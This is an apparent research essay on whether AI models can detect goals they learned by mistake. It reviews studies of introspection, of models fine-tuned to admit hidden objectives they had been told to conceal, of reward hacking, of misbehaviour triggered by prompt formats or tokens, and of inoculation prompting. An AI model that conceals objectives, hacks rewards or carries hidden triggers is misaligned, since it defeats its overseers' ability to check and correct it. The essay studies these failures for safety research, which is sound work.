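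He also tested whether a model could tell which outputs it had intended. When he forced an irrelevant word such as "bread" into a reply, the model described it as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that point, the model described the word as intentional. Its judgment therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. The judgment can also be manipulated, since the model called the word intentional although nobody had given it a reason to write about bread.

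Detecting an injection and identifying it are largely separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the most favorable layer, the Qwen model reported an injection in about 54 percent of usable trials and the Llama model in about 32 percent. Neither reported one in the few dozen trials where nothing had been injected. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer.

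The wrong guesses had little to do with the concept. "Apple" made up almost 75 percent of the specific wrong concepts the Qwen model named, and it was also the Llama model's most common mistake. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is, and then fill in a likely answer. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people explaining their own behavior with plausible guesses.

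Some of the detections may be unreliable. At one of the settings that worked well, the Qwen model also reported 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made this false claim, so a general tendency to answer yes does not explain the whole result. However, the effect depends heavily on the prompt and the layer.

In an added condition, Singh and colleagues told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but did not alter its internal activity. Two models that had seemed to detect injections often reported an injection here too. They did not reliably distinguish text changes from injections even when they could choose "manipulation of the text" as an answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain these results, not that models are incapable of introspection.

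Such a sensitivity would be of little use for finding a proxy. A goal learned in training is part of the model's normal activity and doesn't interrupt it as an injected concept does. A model that had always chosen option A would have nothing unusual to detect when it chose A again.

### Admitting an objective and discovering one

A model might also give a false report because it is concealing something. This is a separate problem from poor self-knowledge, but reducing concealment can look like improving self-knowledge. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, made GPT-4.1 more forthcoming by fine-tuning it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, correctly or incorrectly, and then truthfully reported whether the answer was right.

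They then gave the model a task, such as booking flights for visitors to a conference, along with a hidden objective, such as booking only with American Airlines even though this cost far more. Afterwards they questioned it. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of admissions that were true, with recall $R$, the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted:

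$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The original model never disclosed a hidden objective, so its score was 0. After the fine-tuning, the score averaged 0.98 over four tasks. Answers to further questions revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task.

Li and colleagues wrote these objectives into the model's instructions rather than training them in through rewards. They also told the model to keep them secret. The objective was therefore in the text the model was processing when they questioned it. The fine-tuned model reported its instructions whether or not it had managed to carry them out, which confirms that the method reveals what somebody told the model to do.

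Part of the improvement may come from weaker obedience to the developer, since a model less inclined to follow the developer's instructions will also be less likely to keep the developer's secrets. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the fine-tuned model followed the developer 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues think weaker obedience probably contributed but was not the main cause.

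Another of their experiments shows how much the method depends on what a model already treats as true. They chose very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained it to call those answers false, correctly, it mostly failed to become more honest about hidden objectives. When they trained it to call them true, as it apparently already treated them, much of the effect returned. The training encourages a model to state what it already treats as true. If a model has learned a proxy but has no representation of it that it can put into words, honesty will not help it report the proxy.

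Li and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their results may not apply to objectives that arise in training. In a study from the same year, Marks and colleagues trained a model against a reward model, a second network that scores replies, which had flaws the first model could exploit. They then compared methods of finding out what was wrong with the trained model. Its objective did come from training, but the feedback scored the bad behavior well, so by the test used for CoinRun this was a wrongly specified reward and not a misgeneralized goal.

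The difference matters for people too. An employee whose boss has secretly told him to favor one airline knows what he is hiding, and might admit it if promised leniency. An employee who is really working towards an empty inbox could be unaware of that goal, and so fail to report it even when he answers honestly.

### A test that would combine these methods

None of these studies asked a model that had learned a proxy from correct feedback what it was pursuing before a change in circumstances revealed the proxy. The answer-position training would be a good basis for such an experiment. Researchers could train models with the correct answer always in position A, ask them what they would do if the positions changed, and then shuffle the answers.

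A model that has learned to choose A may also choose A in a multiple-choice question about itself, so it should answer in its own words or see the options in both orders. The questions should also be hard to answer correctly just by describing the training, because "The answer was always A" would be true for every model that received those rewards, including those that kept solving the problems.

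This is why the experiment needs an outsider who knows the training but not the particular model. Suppose researchers train 100 copies of one model with different random choices, and 60 of them follow position while 40 solve the problems. An outsider who predicts "position" every time will be right for 60 of them. The models' reports would be evidence of privileged access only if they were right more often than that, which would require the 40 problem solvers to report something different from the rest. A classifier given only the text of the questions could provide a further check, as in the work by Singh and colleagues.

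Finding suitable models could be the hardest part. The clearest preference for position appeared in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not show it. In the experiments with fictitious characters, the only Qwen3 model that learned to report its weights accurately had 32 billion parameters. The two studies trained different generations of models in different ways, so these sizes are only a rough guide. But a model large enough to describe what it has learned may also be large enough to keep solving the problems. If so, the researchers would have to find a subtler pattern than the position of the answer.

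## Three explanations of why a learned proxy is hard to notice from the inside

The experiment just described could show whether a model can report a proxy before a change in circumstances reveals it. If the model can't, there are three possible explanations. The proxy and the intended goal may have always led to the same behavior in the model's past. Pursuing the proxy may have violated none of the model's own standards, so nothing prompted it to look. Or the model may have lacked a concept of this kind of failure because the people whose writing it learned from lacked one too. Each explanation could also apply to a person, and each suggests a different remedy.

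### A history that fits both goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the situation in which training can't separate two goals. Let $U$ be the goal that training rewards, $\tilde{U}$ some other goal, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of settings that occur in training. There is *goal-environment ambiguity* between the two goals if, in every training setting $\sigma$, exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are best for both:

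$$\text{Best}_\sigma(U) = \text{Best}_\sigma(\tilde{U}) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

One of their examples is an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" require the same answers throughout training. They differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

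Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma about such cases. Suppose a training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, and that in some new setting every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ is very bad for $U$. Then the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. They prove this using an agent that always does what is best for $\tilde{U}$. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for $U$ throughout training, so the method could have produced it. In the new setting, it still does what is best for $\tilde{U}$ and therefore does very badly at $U$.

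The lemma shows only that this can happen, not how likely it is, and real training methods favor some solutions over others. In the answer-position experiment, the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, although always choosing A would have earned the same reward.

An agent that tries to infer its own goal from its past behavior faces the same ambiguity. Imagine a CoinRun agent that remembers all its runs and has to work out whether it is after the coin or the right-hand end of the level. It begins with a probability of 0.3 for the coin and 0.7 for the right end. If a run has probability $p$ when the goal is the coin and $q$ when the goal is the right end, Bayes' rule gives

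$$P(\text{coin} \mid \text{run}) = \frac{0.3\,p}{0.3\,p + 0.7\,q}$$

In an ordinary training level, both goals lead to the same behavior, so $p = q$ and the answer is still 0.3, even after ten thousand more such levels.

Now suppose the coin is somewhere else in one level and the agent takes it. If an agent pursuing the coin would take it with probability 0.95, and an agent heading for the right end would take it with probability 0.05, the probability that this agent is pursuing the coin rises to $0.285/0.32$, or about 0.89. If the agent runs past the coin instead, that probability falls to about 0.02.

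The figure of 0.05 makes the evidence look stronger than it would be in the real game. In the CoinRun follow-up, a scripted player that only moved right still got the coin in 55.5 percent of levels. With $q = 0.555$, taking one coin raises the probability from 0.3 to only 0.42. The agent would have to take the coin in six such levels in a row to get past 0.89. People can misread their own histories in the same way. An employee may treat the memory of an afternoon spent on one customer's problem as proof that he cares about customers, when his inbox just happened to be empty that day.

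An agent can learn which goal it is pursuing from levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal, but training on those levels also helps to correct the goal. Placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of levels made the failure much rarer. An agent that still has a proxy at the end of training has therefore probably met few such levels, or lost little reward in them. Even a few could be informative. If one level in a thousand separated the goals, an agent with a record of 100,000 levels would have about a hundred to examine, but it would have to know which ones to look at.

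All this assumes that an agent can learn about itself only from its history. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a mapping from every possible setting to a policy, including settings that have never occurred. By that definition, what the CoinRun agent would do with a coin in the middle of the level was settled before anyone moved the coin. Its history didn't include that fact, but an agent able to consult its own dispositions would not need the history. The girl who worked for grades could have asked herself whether she would still read about volcanoes if there were no exam. In the self-prediction experiments, language models could sometimes predict simple features of their replies to hypothetical prompts.

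This is a good reply, but somebody has to think of the right imaginary case, and the answer to it may not come from the disposition itself. The girl might say yes because she thinks of herself as curious, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained their choices with reasons that seemed plausible.

Rewarding a model for describing its goal correctly could make matters worse. Friedl and colleagues' paper is mainly about how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly about things its developers can't observe. They call a system an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer its evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, then, under certain conditions, every system that performs optimally will repeat those mistakes instead of stating its own best guess. Even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training,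 training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

These theorems concern facts about the system's environment, but similar reasoning seems to apply to its goal. Developers who believed that the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin would reward it for answering "the coin" when asked about its goal. It would learn to give that answer whatever it was actually pursuing.

### Nothing that feels like a mistake

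People notice many of their faults because they feel guilty, have to make an effort to resist, or are surprised when things turn out badly. These reactions depend on a standard or an expectation. The dieter who eats ice cream has broken a resolution, and the child who licks a metal pole expected to enjoy it.

Someone pursuing a learned proxy may have no such warning. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate of future reward rose sharply near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. This estimate was the system's running measure of how well things were going, and it went up as the agent ran past the coin.

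Some people who write about AI object to the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests that the system had the right idea and extended it wrongly, as a child who has learned "walked" and "jumped" may say "goed". They point out that the system may never have had the right idea. Early humans, for instance, had no concept of genetic fitness to misapply. On this view, calling the result a mistake means only that it was not what somebody wanted.

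The term "misgeneralization" can be defended by reading it the way we read a programmer's complaint that her software did the wrong thing. She means that it departed from her plan, not that it failed by its own standards. Both sides can agree that the standard belongs to the designers, which is why the system itself might detect no error.

The same critics distinguish two ways a goal can go wrong. The system may have a distorted version of the intended concept, like an employee who takes "good service" to mean "fast service". Or it may have several motives that happen to balance in a way that produces the intended behavior, until circumstances upset the balance. For example, a teacher might enjoy her subject, like an orderly room and want her pupils to like her. These motives add up to good teaching in a small school, but in a large, noisy one her liking for order outweighs the others and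 she spends most lessons on silent copying. None of her motives has changed, so even careful attention to her feelings might not reveal a new one.

However, a system can check its behavior against a goal it doesn't share. A language model may know what its developers want, because they have told it or because it has read about them, and it could compare this with what it does. A person can do the same with a job description. The comparison requires only a statement of the intended goal and a record of behavior, so it doesn't depend on feeling guilty.

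That record helps only if it includes occasions when the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions. If every message last year was urgent, the employee who values an empty inbox will find that his conduct perfectly matched "serve customers well". In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how clean such a record can look. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful replies, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when the prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave such answers 22.3 percent of the time.

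Another set of models trained on recipes that contained poison only when the dish was fish. A version of GPT-4o trained on a set in which 20 percent of the recipes were poisoned gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

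The training examples in these cases were themselves bad, so these are not cases of goal misgeneralization. But they show that a model could compare hundreds of its everyday replies with what its developers wanted and find no difference. To find one, it would have to include replies about fishing trips, and Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who didn't know about the bad training data would be unlikely to think of that.

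A successful comparison also might not change anything. The employee who agrees that careful answers matter more than an empty inbox, but still works to empty it, has made the comparison and can now report the proxy. He may feel no more conflict about it than before.

### No word for the failure

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems have different concepts, so people should invent words for the concepts that only one side has. A useful new word, such as their example "doomscroll", is specific enough to be informative and general enough to use often.

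They also think a new word can keep researchers from reading human traits into machines. When researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether text was positive or negative, they called it a "sentiment neuron", a name that makes it easy to forget that the network's version of sentiment may differ from ours. The words "hoarding" and "overcautious" carried a similar risk for the game-playing agents described earlier.

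Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough. They accept that a long description could probably convey any concept, but reply that people can't easily think or talk with long descriptions. Someone who had no word for "house" and had to describe one every time would struggle to come up with "houseboat". Goal misgeneralization is an example of the problem, because explaining it in ordinary words takes several sentences, and few people will apply such a long explanation to their own behavior during an everyday task.

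Their paper includes a method for teaching a language model a new word. The researchers add the word to the model's vocabulary and train only its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example contains a request that uses the word, a response that fits the intended meaning, and a response that doesn't. In one test, a Gemma model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen number. Adding a new word that meant roughly "varied" to the prompt improved its chances considerably.

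The follow-up is more relevant to self-report, because it also asked the model what its new words meant. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a small Gemma model words for seven kinds of response, including flattering, incorrect and single-sentence answers. They measured how much of the difference between the model's usual behavior and the training examples each word produced:

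$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{x - b}{t - b}$$

Here $b$ is the model's usual score, $t$ is the score of the training examples, and $x$ is the score when the prompt contains the new word. The average was 92 percent.

The model could often describe these words, although its training had contained no descriptions of them. It explained the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers tested the explanations by putting them into the prompt in place of the word. Long explanations, which a stronger model had composed from the model's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 percent of the gap on average. The first one-word synonym the model offered closed 25 percent. The results for long explanations varied by word. A word that made the model say "like" very often closed the whole gap, but its explanation closed only 32 percent.

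Some synonyms worked for no reason that a person could see. The model suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to a single sentence. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. A model's own word for a tendency can therefore be accurate, in the sense that it reliably produces the tendency, even if a human reader can't learn anything about the tendency from it.

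Teaching a model a word for one proxy would run into the ambiguity described above. The model learned each new word from pairs of responses, one with the feature and one without. If the short response in every pair had also been the only polite one, the word could have come to mean "short" or "polite". To teach a word for "runs to the wall", researchers would need examples in which the wall and the coin were in different places, and they could already see from those examples what the agent was doing.

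### What the word "cheating" does

Reward hacking, in which a system earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its designers score it, is what people ordinarily call cheating. It is a useful comparison because changing whether the behavior counts as cheating can change what a model learns.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to hack their rewards during reinforcement learning and then began to misbehave in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues report that presenting the hacks as permitted during training reduced this wider misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation is that models learn from human text to associate such hacks with bad character, and that the permission breaks this association. Similarly, a student who is allowed to use a calculator has no reason to conclude from using it that she is a cheat.

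This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated it in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by training a model on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training. The model then answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so there was less pressure during training to change how the model behaved in general.

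The prompt had to describe the trait. To limit the wider effects of training on insecure code, Tan and colleagues tried a prompt that called the model malicious and another that said its code often contained subtle errors. Both worked, but a prompt with nearly the same wording as the second and no mention of errors did not. The description could be fairly general, though. In another experiment, the model learned to misbehave whenever a particular string of symbols appeared. A prompt saying that it behaved unusually in response to "an unusual token" weakened the effect without identifying the string.

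By analogy, a general description of learned proxies might influence training even if nobody knew which proxy a model was learning. None of these experiments tested that, and a prompt can still trigger the behavior that inoculation is meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler when a question asks for its answer in a certain format. Without inoculation, the model did this 31 percent of the time. When they trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of ten training runs produced models that almost never identified as Hitler without a system prompt. With the training instruction restored, those models did so nearly every time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

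The reframing had tied the behavior to a certain kind of prompt without removing it, so a model that checked its ordinary replies for the behavior would have little chance of finding it. In further experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, such effects were weaker when the training examples included written reasoning and, in two of three models, when the model had written its own training examples, but neither change reliably removed them.

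A name like "cheating" helps people recognize the behavior. It also connects the behavior to a whole character, and that connection may be how the damage spreads in language models. A learned proxy has no such name. This may make a model less likely to conclude that it is generally bad, but it also means that no familiar word prompts the model to check.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character the company hopes the model will have. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not turn out as intended. It compares this to the way people can discover flaws in themselves without abandoning their deeper values. The comparison prepares a model to accept evidence of a learned proxy calmly, but it is less helpful for finding one, because the human flaws that come to mind first,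 such as a bad temper or laziness, are ones that people usually recognize.

There may also be no missing word, since anyone can say in plain English, "I may have learned the wrong thing." That sentence applies even in cases of correct feedback and good faith. A special term would be shorter, but the speaker could not learn from either one whether it was true. In the CoinRun example, an agent that learned the phrase "goal misgeneralization" after ten thousand ordinary levels would still assign a probability of 0.3 to the coin as its goal.

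That calculation assumed the agent was already considering both goals, but a concept can also help by bringing a goal under consideration in the first place. If the agent has never considered that it might be after anything but the coin, it gives "right end" a probability of zero. Bayes' rule will then keep it at zero however many coins the agent runs past, and each one will look like an accident. If learning the concept raises the probability to just 0.01, then running past one coin raises it to 0.16 and running past a second raises it to 0.78 (using 0.95 and 0.05 as before).

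### What each explanation predicts

If these explanations are right, different kinds of help should make a proxy easier to notice:

| Why the proxy is hard to notice | What should help | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The history fits both goals | Varied test cases, real or imagined, in which the goals call for different actions | The agent sees itself choose the proxy in such cases and still reports the intended goal |
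| No standard of its own is broken | A clear statement of the intended goal to compare with its behavior | The agent has the statement and a record that separates the goals, but its reports don't improve |
| The concept is missing | An explanation of goal misgeneralization, with examples from other settings | Agents that know the concept report their proxies no better than agents that don't |

Researchers could compare these remedies by extending the answer-position experiment. After training models on questions whose correct answer is always in position A, they could show one group its own choices on questions with shuffled answers, without any reward that might retrain it. They could give a second group a description of what the designers wanted, a third a description of CoinRun, and a fourth no help. They would then ask all four groups to predict their answers to new shuffled questions.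 The same comparison would work with people.

The remedies should also be tried together, because two of them seem to depend on the third. If both goals led to the same action in every recorded case, neither the concept nor a statement of the intended goal can show which goal the person was following. Varied cases can work alone, at least for someone willing to believe what they show. But a person is unlikely to look for such cases without some reason to suspect a difference, which the concept or the stated goal could supply. The employee with the tidy inbox might never ask what he would do on a day when fast replies did harm unless he had heard of someone else who learned the wrong lesson from good advice.
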